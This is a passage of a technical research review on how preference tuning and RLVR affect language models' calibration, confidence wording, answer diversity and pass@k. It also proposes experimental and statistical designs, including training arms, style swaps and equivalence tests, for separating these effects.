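Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measured how confident models are in answers they write in their own words, which option letters can't measure. They sampled 50 replies to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", and used the largest group's share of the replies as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using mathematics and trivia questions.

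Base models, including small ones, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly. Instruction-tuned models were often overconfident. A comparison that followed one model, Mistral 7B, through SFT and then DPO comes closer to isolating the effect of the preference stage. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT versions were better calibrated.

Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference to the training loss. Suppose a model gives one of two answers a probability of 0.7 on questions where that answer is right 60% of the time. Its average next-token loss is 0.696, and lowering the probability to 0.6 would reduce the loss to 0.673. Pretraining and SFT therefore push the model towards calibration, at least when it can predict its own answers before it starts writing.

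Rewarding correct answers has a different effect. If the model samples its preferred answer with probability $q$, its average accuracy in this example is

$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q,$$

which keeps rising until $q = 1$. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* makes a more general argument about RLVR. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) attributes overconfidence to rewarding whole responses for being correct, and argues that the training updates that improve accuracy conflict with those that improve calibration. A preference reward would create the same pressure whenever it favours the model's most common answer.

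Tuning may also make answers depend more on the wording of the question. In *Mapping from Meaning* (2025), the base Llama 2 model was well calibrated on individual paraphrases of a question, while the RLHF-trained chat model's answers varied more between paraphrases. A chat model can thus be very consistent across repeated answers to the same prompt but less consistent when the wording changes.

### Confidence in words

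Reward models can encourage a language model to sound confident. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) made two copies of each answer in a preference test, one with a confidence score between 7 and 10 and the other with a score between 0 and 3. The reward models consistently rated the high-confidence copy higher, even when the answer was the worse of its original pair.

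Released models showed a matching pattern on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. The stated confidence scores varied for the SFT versions of Llama 3 8B and Tülu 2 7B but were mostly high for the versions trained with PPO or DPO.

Leng and colleagues conclude that PPO generally raised accuracy but worsened calibration. Their results for Llama 3 8B only partly support the claim about calibration, because ECE fell in 9 of 12 comparisons. On GSM8K with step-by-step reasoning, ECE fell from 0.437 to 0.257 as accuracy rose from 54.8% to 73.9%. If the model was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence equals accuracy plus ECE, or about 98.5% before PPO and 99.6% after. ECE would then have fallen because accuracy rose while confidence stayed near 100%. The model hardly improved at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, since AUC rose only from 0.51 to 0.52.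 On Mistral 7B, most changes in ECE were small, and they went in both directions.

Training can penalise a model for hedging. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a reward model from the OpenAssistant project gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatically confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between plain and hedged statements implies that people would choose the plain one 99.7% of the time. Emphatic statements also scored well below plain ones, so the reward model penalised hedging more than it rewarded displays of certainty. Language models still favoured confident expressions over hedges at the highest possible temperature, so adjusting the temperature doesn't fix wording as it fixed option probabilities.

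A model's stated confidence is still sometimes a better guide to its accuracy than its probabilities are. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that RLHF generally worsened the calibration of Llama 70B's probabilities. For ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 2, confidence stated in words and then adjusted with a temperature was generally better calibrated than the models' probabilities, often with less than half the ECE.

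The problem persists in newer large reasoning models. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that a model whose stated confidence starts in a narrow range explores too few alternatives for reinforcement learning to correct that confidence. Adding an SFT stage before reinforcement learning, with confidence targets based on the model's own repeated attempts, improved calibration across 16 benchmarks.

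Benchmark scoring also pushes models to sound sure. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". On these benchmarks, a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns more on average (0.2 points) than admitting uncertainty. Training for benchmark accuracy can therefore produce overconfident answers even without using human preferences.

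### Loss of diversity

Small differences in reward can greatly reduce the variety of a model's answers. If one answer's reward is $\Delta r$ higher than another's, the optimum of the KL-penalised objective multiplies its probability relative to the other by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$. InstructGPT's usual $\beta$ was 0.02, so a reward difference of 0.1 would give a factor of $e^5$, or 148, even though it means that only 52.5% of people would choose the better-scoring answer. Real training stops short of the optimum, but a weak KL penalty still lets a slight majority preference make good alternatives much less likely.

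Kirk and colleagues (2023) found that RLHF significantly reduces output diversity. Mukobi and colleagues observed an extreme form of this when they ran SuperHF without a KL penalty. The model got the highest rewards but wrote very similar answers to different prompts. The repeated phrases in their collapsed models included apologies, irrelevant platitudes and claims to work in technical support. With a strong KL penalty, SuperHF's reward was slightly lower, but its answers remained almost as varied as plain LLaMA's.

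Narrower answers can hurt when a model must predict what different people will do, though they may do little harm on a test with one correct answer per question. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 base models with tuned versions from the same developers. For each decision in a game, the researchers correlated the model's probabilities for choices such as "accept" and "reject" with what people had done. The table shows the number of pairs in which each version predicted better, after the researchers excluded pairs with unreliable or weak predictions. The last two rows are approximate because they come from reported ratios.

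| Setting | Base model better | Tuned model better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over several rounds | 75 | 4 |
| Repeated persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Price negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated games with a payoff table | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot games with a payoff table | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between two lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Base models predicted better than tuned models in games with several rounds, where people could respond to the other side's earlier behavior. Tuned models predicted better in one-shot games, lotteries and the first round of the longer games. When both versions received the same prompt format, base models were still the better predictors about five times as often in the longer games, so format doesn't explain their lead.

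Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart argue that tuning moves predictions towards how people are supposed to act. In one-shot games, the tuned models came closer to the Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, and people tended to follow it too. Bluffing and retaliation matter more in longer games. A general loss of diversity can't easily explain the results, because it should have hurt the tuned models in one-shot games as well as longer ones. The tuned models had usually been through both SFT and preference tuning, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF.

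Further training can restore some lost variety. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) use "calibration" differently, to mean that a model's outputs follow a requested distribution. They trained 12 models to produce random numbers from stated distributions, and this typically cut the error on new distributions by a factor of two to four. The models also gave more varied replies to requests such as naming a random city.

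Some of these models got worse at arithmetic. The researchers always took the most probable next token in this test, so more random sampling can't explain the decline. The result shows that spreading probability more widely can make a model worse at arithmetic, but it doesn't show that concentrating probability had made these models better at it.

### More reliable answers or more solvable problems

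Comparing pass@k for small and large $k$ can show whether training made a model more reliable or widened the range of problems it can solve. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, pass@k is $1 - (1-p)^k$. In the following ten-problem example, training concentrates probability on answers that were already common.

| Problems | Success per attempt, before | Success per attempt, after |
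|---|---|---|
| Six | 50% | 90% |
| Two | 5% | 0.5% |
| Two | 0% | 0% |
| Average pass@1 | 31% | 54% |
| Average pass@32 | 76% | 63% |

After training, the model solves far more problems when it gets a single attempt at each. But with 32 attempts, the original model solves more, because it still sometimes finds the rare solutions. Researchers call this change sharpening.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared RLVR models with their base models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RLVR models did better with one or a few attempts, but the base models overtook them when the number of attempts, $k$, was large. The base models could already produce the trained models' reasoning paths, so Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model limits what RLVR can achieve. Distillation from a stronger model,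 by contrast, could add new ways of reasoning.

Large values of $k$ can overstate what a base model can do. On a question with four options, 32 random guesses will almost certainly include the right one. Guessing is harder when the answer is a number or a program, but a correct final number can still follow from faulty reasoning. The evidence about reasoning paths partly addresses this objection because it also covers how the models reached their answers.

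Training before RLVR may also determine whether RLVR sharpens a model. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch and applied RLVR to checkpoints saved along the way. Applying RLVR directly to these base models raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K. In one early checkpoint, pass@1 rose from about 2% to 18%. When they applied SFT first, SFT raised pass@32 considerably, and RLVR then raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32.

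Bansal and colleagues suggest that SFT had already shown the model solutions to the same questions, leaving RLVR mainly to refine them. The base model could still set a limit, because they tested at most 32 attempts and it might have caught up with more. The reward also included a term for correct formatting, so some of the gain could come from answers that the grader could now read. Training failed under certain random seeds for some of the earliest versions, and the main results exclude those runs.

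Both studies concern RLVR. RLHF has the same kind of optimum, so it can concentrate probability in the same way, but a preference reward may concentrate it on a persuasive wrong answer. The evidence for preference tuning is less direct. Munjal and colleagues compared base and tuned models over 20 attempts, but they used different sampling methods, and the tuned models had been through several training stages. Ivison and colleagues found a 16-point gain on GSM8K from PPO with a learned preference reward, but they scored single answers, so the gain could reflect sharpening, newly solvable problems or both. The DPO version of Mistral 7B is overconfident, which is consistent with sharpening but doesn't show whether the range of problems it can solve changed.

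### Calibration as a side effect

*Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests a method that corrects overconfidence by predicting a separate temperature for each token. It improved the calibration of RLHF models by 10% to 50% over earlier methods and preserved RLHF's performance gains. If overconfidence had caused the benchmark gains, removing it should have removed them too.

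Leng and colleagues instead changed the reward during PPO. One of their methods raises the reward for high stated confidence if the answer scores above a running average, and lowers it if the answer scores below. When Llama 3 8B answered CommonsenseQA questions directly, this method lowered ECE from 0.173 under ordinary PPO to 0.046, while accuracy went from 76.4% to 77.0%. The model's Arena-Hard score was 13.7, compared with 14.6 for ordinary PPO and 10.0 for SFT, so most of the preference gain remained. AUC stayed at 0.58, which suggests the model had mainly learned to state lower confidence in general.

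These results indicate that overconfidence is a side effect of training, not the source of the benchmark gains. Comparisons between tests and between models also support this. Kadavath and colleagues saw no obvious causal connection between accuracy and calibration across tasks in a large benchmark collection, and Nakkiran and colleagues found no correlation between the two among base models that answered directly.

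The same concentration of probability that makes a model overconfident can raise its score if the evaluator samples the answers. In the earlier two-option example, sampled accuracy rises from 67% before training to 72% after, although the most probable option is right 75% of the time in both cases. Further concentration could raise sampled accuracy to at most 75%. An evaluator who always took the most probable option would see no gain.

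Concentration can improve calibration if the starting model is underconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues found that when base models reasoned step by step on GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right, but many individual attempts gave a different one. Making the common answer more frequent would bring a model's confidence closer to its accuracy and raise its score on single attempts, even if it could solve no additional problems.

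## Study designs that can separate the mechanisms

Researchers could separate the effects of RLHF by training several versions of one model with different rewards, then rewriting each version's answers in the others' styles without changing the claims. Comparing the versions would show which kind of reward produces a gain, and comparing ratings of the original and rewritten answers would show whether raters respond to style or to content. Existing studies have done many of these steps, but none appears to combine them.

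### One checkpoint, four kinds of training

The study starts from a single SFT checkpoint. Researchers keep one copy unchanged and train four others, known as the arms of the experiment.

| Arm | Further training | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Continued SFT | More example answers | Shows what extra training does without a reward |
| Length only | Reinforcement learning towards a target length | Shows what longer answers and reinforcement learning do when nothing judges the content |
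| Correctness | RLVR | Shows how much accuracy these prompts can add |
| Human preference | RLHF | Shows the effect under study |

All four arms should use the same prompts. If the preference arm trained on chat and the correctness arm on mathematics, a difference between them could come from either the reward or the subject. Every training prompt must have an answer key, because the correctness reward needs one. That excludes open-ended requests from training, though the researchers can still use them for testing.

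The preference arm runs first because its average answer length sets the target for the length-only arm. Singhal and colleagues found that training with a length reward did nearly as well as training with a learned reward in simulated comparisons, so the length-only arm is a strong baseline.

The three reinforcement learning arms can easily be given equal computation by having each sample the same number of answers and make the same number of updates. Continued SFT samples no answers, so with equal computation it would make more updates. Running it twice, once with equal computation and once with equal updates, would show whether the extra updates matter. The researchers should also record each arm's KL divergence from the checkpoint, since one reward may simply move the model further than another.

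Suppose the preference arm then wins 60% of comparisons against the checkpoint, the length-only arm wins 59%, and continued SFT wins 51%. Training on the learned reward would have increased approval only slightly more than rewarding length alone. If the correctness arm gained ten points on new questions and the preference arm gained six, people's choices would have contained much of the useful information about correctness.

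### Blind raters and answer keys

Raters should not know which arm an answer came from, and the two answers should appear in random order. One group of raters chooses the answer they prefer. A separate group estimates how likely each answer is to be correct, so that the question about correctness doesn't influence the preference votes. Some of the questions shown to both groups have known correct answers, which lets the researchers count how often people approve of wrong ones.

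Payment can distort stated confidence. For each program, Wen and colleagues paid raters 9 dollars for a correct judgement made with full confidence, 4 dollars at 75% confidence and 2 dollars for "unsure". Wrong judgements earned 1 dollar at full confidence and 2 dollars at 75%. A rater who thought a program was 60% likely to be correct could therefore expect 5.80 dollars for claiming full confidence, 3.20 dollars for claiming 75% and 2 dollars for answering "unsure". The researchers deliberately discouraged "unsure" and warn against treating the answers as true probabilities.

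A better scheme pays 10 dollars minus ten times the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 or 0. The same rater would then expect to earn 7.60 dollars from reporting 60% and 6 dollars from claiming certainty, so the honest report would have the higher expected payment.

The study also needs checks on its measurements. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that compares two samples from the same model, where there is no true effect, and also includes known changes it should detect. Here, raters would compare two answers from one checkpoint, and each should win about half the time. They would also judge some answers with deliberate errors. If they missed those errors, a lack of preference for the more accurate arm would mean little.

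### Exchanging style while keeping the claims

The style swap takes answers to the same prompts from the SFT checkpoint and the preference arm. A language model rewrites each answer in the other version's style, changing layout, tone and wording but not claims. With the originals, this gives four combinations of content and style, and raters compare each with an answer from the same opponent. The win rates here are invented.

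| | SFT style | Preference-trained style |
|---|---|---|
| SFT content | 40% | 52% |
| Preference-trained content | 44% | 58% |

The new style adds 12 points to the old content and 14 to the new. The new content adds 4 points in the old style and 6 in the new. Averaging each pair gives

$$\text{style} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(52-40)+(58-44)\big] = 13, \qquad \text{content} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(44-40)+(58-52)\big] = 5.$$

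Together they make up the whole 18-point gain. The interaction is the extra benefit of combining the two changes:

$$(58-44)-(52-40) = 2.$$

An interaction could arise if clear headings helped readers notice better arguments. It could also depend on the scale, because equal changes in log odds do not always produce equal changes in percentage points. The scale hardly matters in this example, because without an interaction the last win rate would be 56% if the effects added up in percentage points and 56.1% if they added up in log odds.

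The interaction is much harder to detect than the main effects. At the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about 770 independent judgements per combination for an 80% chance of detecting the five-point content effect. It needs about 19,000 per combination for the same chance of detecting the two-point interaction.

Rewriting can itself create an interaction. Suppose the researchers rewrote only the swapped answers, and rewriting made any answer slightly less appealing. A loss of one point in each swapped combination would produce the entire two-point interaction in the table. The average effects of style and content would not change, because the losses cancel.

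In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) developed the double rewriting that Bharadwaj and colleagues used to cancel such side effects. When Reber and colleagues reversed the sentiment of answers from Anthropic's preference data and then restored it, a reward model's scores did not return to their original distribution, so the rewriting had evidently changed something besides sentiment.

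The method gives an unbiased estimate if the rewriter's side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the reward simply adds to that of the property under study. The first assumption would hold if the rewriter corrected typing errors in both directions, but not if it added explanations when lengthening answers and removed explanations when shortening them.

Checkers who don't know the source of each text can list its claims and mark any that the rewriter added, removed or changed. On questions with answer keys, a program can also confirm that the final answer is the same. The researchers then discard failed rewrites for all four combinations and report how many they discarded. A high failure rate would limit the result to answers whose style is easy to change.

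*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) shows how difficult it is to hold content fixed. It presents correct and incorrect answers in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting. GPT-4o made the concise versions by summarising, which cut correct chat answers from an average of 351 tokens to 40 and must have removed content. GPT-4o was supposed to remove only the formatting from the detailed versions, but correct answers to safety prompts fell from 385 tokens to 172, a drop that formatting symbols alone are unlikely to explain.

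The benchmark tests reward models rather than people, but it crosses correctness with style, as the style swap requires. When the incorrect answer had the more favoured style, a leading reward model chose the correct one only 46.6% of the time. In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct description of Schrödinger's cat, 4.47 to a version that replaced "superposition" with "entanglement", and 4.66 to a longer version with the same mistake.

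### Why statistical control for length is not enough

A cheaper approach is mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. Researchers would measure how much RLHF lengthens answers, estimate how strongly length predicts votes within each arm, and multiply the two. This fails when longer answers contain more content and length itself also sways raters.

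Let $T$ be 1 for the preference arm and 0 for the checkpoint, $L$ the extra length of an answer in hundreds of tokens, and $C$ its useful content. Suppose

$$\text{log odds of winning} = bL + cC, \qquad C = kL + uT.$$

Here $b$ is the raters' taste for length itself, $c$ their taste for content, $k$ the content that comes with each extra hundred tokens, and $u$ the content that training adds at the same length. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

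$$\text{log odds of winning} = (b + ck)L + cu\,T.$$

A regression on length and training can estimate the sum $b + ck$ but can't separate the two terms. Suppose training adds 100 tokens and the sum is 0.4, which raises the win rate from 50% to 60%. Raters might like length for its own sake ($b = 0.4$, $ck = 0$) or care only about the content that comes with it ($b = 0$, $ck = 0.4$). The data would look the same in both cases, and the analysis would attribute the whole gain to length. Adding 100 tokens of empty padding would distinguish them, because the win rate would rise to 60% in the first case and stay at 50% in the second. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) similarly separates desirability, which does not depend on length, from information mass, which does.

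Randomly assigning models to training arms doesn't solve this, because answer length still varies within each arm for other reasons. Difficult questions might lead to longer answers and more mistakes, which would make raters seem to dislike long answers. Arena's style regression has the same weakness.

The length-only arm doesn't fully separate length from content either, since a model may add content to reach its target length. A direct test would give raters the original answer, a padded version with the same claims, and an equally long version with additional claims that checkers had confirmed. Comparing the padded version with the original measures the effect of added length, and comparing the two long versions measures the effect of added content.

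### Results that would count against each explanation

The arms and the style swap show where a gain comes from, but explaining a rise in benchmark accuracy requires further tests. Each explanation predicts that some change to the test will shrink or remove the tuned model's lead.

| Explanation | Test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Training elicited written reasoning | Put the same worked solutions in every version's prompt | The tuned model keeps its whole lead |
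| Training taught the answer format | Compare the probabilities of the answer options | The lead is as large as with written answers |
| Training raised confidence uniformly | Fit one temperature on half the questions and check calibration on the rest | The tuned model is still miscalibrated, or it ranks the options differently |
| Training concentrated probability on answers that were already common | Compare pass@k over many attempts | The tuned model still leads when $k$ is large |

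If a version keeps its lead in one of these tests, that is stronger evidence against the explanation being tested than losing the lead would be for it. Worked solutions can help one version more than another, so the researchers should try several prompts on a separate set of questions and choose the best one for each version.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends scoring tests that need no written reasoning by the probability the model assigns to the correct option, which removes sampling noise. He advises against lowering the temperature to reduce that noise, because doing so can change the average score.

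For pass@k, every version needs the same sampling method. If a model produces $N$ answers to a question and $c$ of them are correct, the estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{N-c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{N}{k}.$$

Two correct answers out of 64 give a pass@32 of 75%, so a question the checkpoint rarely answers correctly can still add a lot to its score.

### Showing that accuracy did not change

A statistically nonsignificant change in accuracy doesn't show that accuracy stayed the same. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains how to use two one-sided tests (TOST) to support the conclusion that it did.

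The researchers first choose the largest change they would consider unimportant, such as one percentage point. They then run two tests, one to reject a loss of at least one point and one to reject a gain of at least one point. If both tests reject at the 5% level, the researchers conclude that the true change is smaller than one point in either direction. This happens when the whole 90% confidence interval falls between −1 and +1.

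If the exams are treated as a random sample, the 90% interval for the difference between GPT-4's exam results before and after post-training runs from about −1.9 to +2.5 points. The results would therefore support equivalence within three points but not within one or two.

The number of questions a study needs depends on how many change outcome. Each question scores +1 if only the tuned version gets it right, −1 if only the checkpoint does, and 0 otherwise. If a share $p_d$ of questions change outcome and the gains and losses cancel, the variance of these scores is $p_d$. For a margin $m$, the number of paired questions is

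$$n = \frac{(z_{0.95} + z_{0.90})^2\,p_d}{m^2} = \frac{(1.645 + 1.282)^2 \times 0.20}{0.01^2} \approx 17{,}100.$$

This gives the test an 80% chance of confirming equivalence if there is no true difference (80% power). If 20% of GSM8K's problems change outcome, the benchmark is large enough to confirm equivalence within about 3.6 points, but not within one point. If the true change were half a point, confirming that it is within one point would take about 49,500 questions.

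The formula uses $z_{0.90}$ because the test can fail at either end of the margin, so each end gets half of the 20% risk of failure. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) uses $z_{0.80}$, or 0.842, which would lower the required sample size here to about 12,400 but leave the test with only 60% power. Using $z_{0.90}$ instead raises Singh's requirement for a two-point margin on MMLU from 2,164 questions to about 3,000.

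Singh's data are still a useful guide to how many questions change outcome. Across 1,707 comparisons of compressed models with their originals, the median share was 12%. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of these they got different questions right. RLHF may change more answers than compression does, so researchers should measure its $p_d$ in a pilot study before choosing a sample size.

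Studies should also fix the scoring rule in advance. Singh raised one model's GSM8K accuracy from 23.2% to 56.6% just by changing how a program extracted answers from the same outputs.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) proposes a one-sided McNemar test to detect a drop in accuracy. The test uses only the questions whose outcome changed. If accuracy is the same, each change is equally likely to be a gain (wrong to right) or a loss (right to wrong). With 100 changes, 60 or more losses would occur by chance about 3% of the time. Fewer than 60 losses would not establish that accuracy is the same.

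### How many votes and training runs

For a win rate $w$, the number of independent comparisons needed to distinguish it from 50% is approximately

$$n = \frac{(z_{0.975} + z_{0.80})^2 \times 0.25}{(w - 0.5)^2}.$$

If raters compare the two arms directly, detecting a 52% win rate with 80% power takes about 4,900 comparisons, and detecting 55% takes about 785. If they compare each arm with a common opponent of similar strength, detecting the smaller difference takes about 9,800 comparisons per arm. The style swap needs the common opponent, but the main comparisons between arms can be direct.

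Votes are not independent if several people judge the same answers. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* gives the standard correction, which multiplies the sample size by $1 + (q-1)\rho$, where $q$ is the number of judgements in each group and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. With ten judgements per prompt and a correlation of 0.1, the required number of comparisons rises from 4,900 to about 9,300. Repeated judgements by one rater need a similar correction.

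Benchmark questions can also come in groups. On DROP, where many questions share a passage, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points after accounting for the groups, compared with 0.44 when treating every question as independent. Seventeen thousand questions about a few hundred passages would therefore provide far less information than the same number of independent questions.

Five versions of the model allow ten pairwise comparisons. If these were independent tests with no true effects, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 40%. The software library *evalci* (2026) applies Holm's correction to all pairwise comparisons. With ten comparisons, the smallest p-value must be below 0.005, the next below 0.0056, and so on. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends Miller's paired analysis so that researchers can first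 test all the versions together.

More test questions can't make up for too few training runs. A test with 17,000 questions might show that two particular models are equally accurate, but another pair trained with different random seeds could differ. *MoE-Sieve* (2026) applied the TOST equivalence test to eight paired runs of two fine-tuning methods. On GSM8K, the methods were equivalent within one point. On Spider, the average difference was only 0.30 points, but the interval ran from −2.04 to +2.64, too wide to establish equivalence even within two points.

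If the difference between arms had a standard deviation of two points across runs, confirming equivalence within one point would take about 34 pairs of runs. For large models, that requires a lot of compute. A smaller model or a wider margin would make the study feasible, and researchers should make that choice before they see the results.

### What existing studies cover

Each of the closest studies covers part of the design.

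| Study | What it includes | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Preference-type and correctness rewards from one SFT model per task, blind raters, answer keys | Length-only and continued-SFT arms |
| Singhal and colleagues | Length-only and learned rewards from the same SFT model | Human raters, a correctness reward |
| Yuan | One SFT checkpoint, eight seeds, TOST with a margin fixed in advance | Human preferences and raters |
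| Bharadwaj and colleagues | Double rewriting judged by people | Answers from before and after RLHF |
| Liu and colleagues | Correctness crossed with style | Human preference votes, fixed content across styles |

*Beyond the Surface* (2025) rewrote models' answers in new styles, checked that their meaning had barely changed, and measured how much LLM judges favoured their own answers. Rewriting in a humorous style reduced this bias from 8.4% to 5.9% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, so style explained part of the bias but probably not all of it. Using the same procedure with human raters on answers from before and after RLHF would come close to the style swap.

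Wen and colleagues' reading task is a practical starting point for the full study because it already has questions, answer keys and a procedure for raters. Researchers would need to give the model and the reward model the full passages, as Chandna and colleagues did in their critique, then add the two missing arms and several seeds. Wen and colleagues' 250 questions per version were enough to find large increases in false approval, but far too few to show that accuracy stayed within one point.
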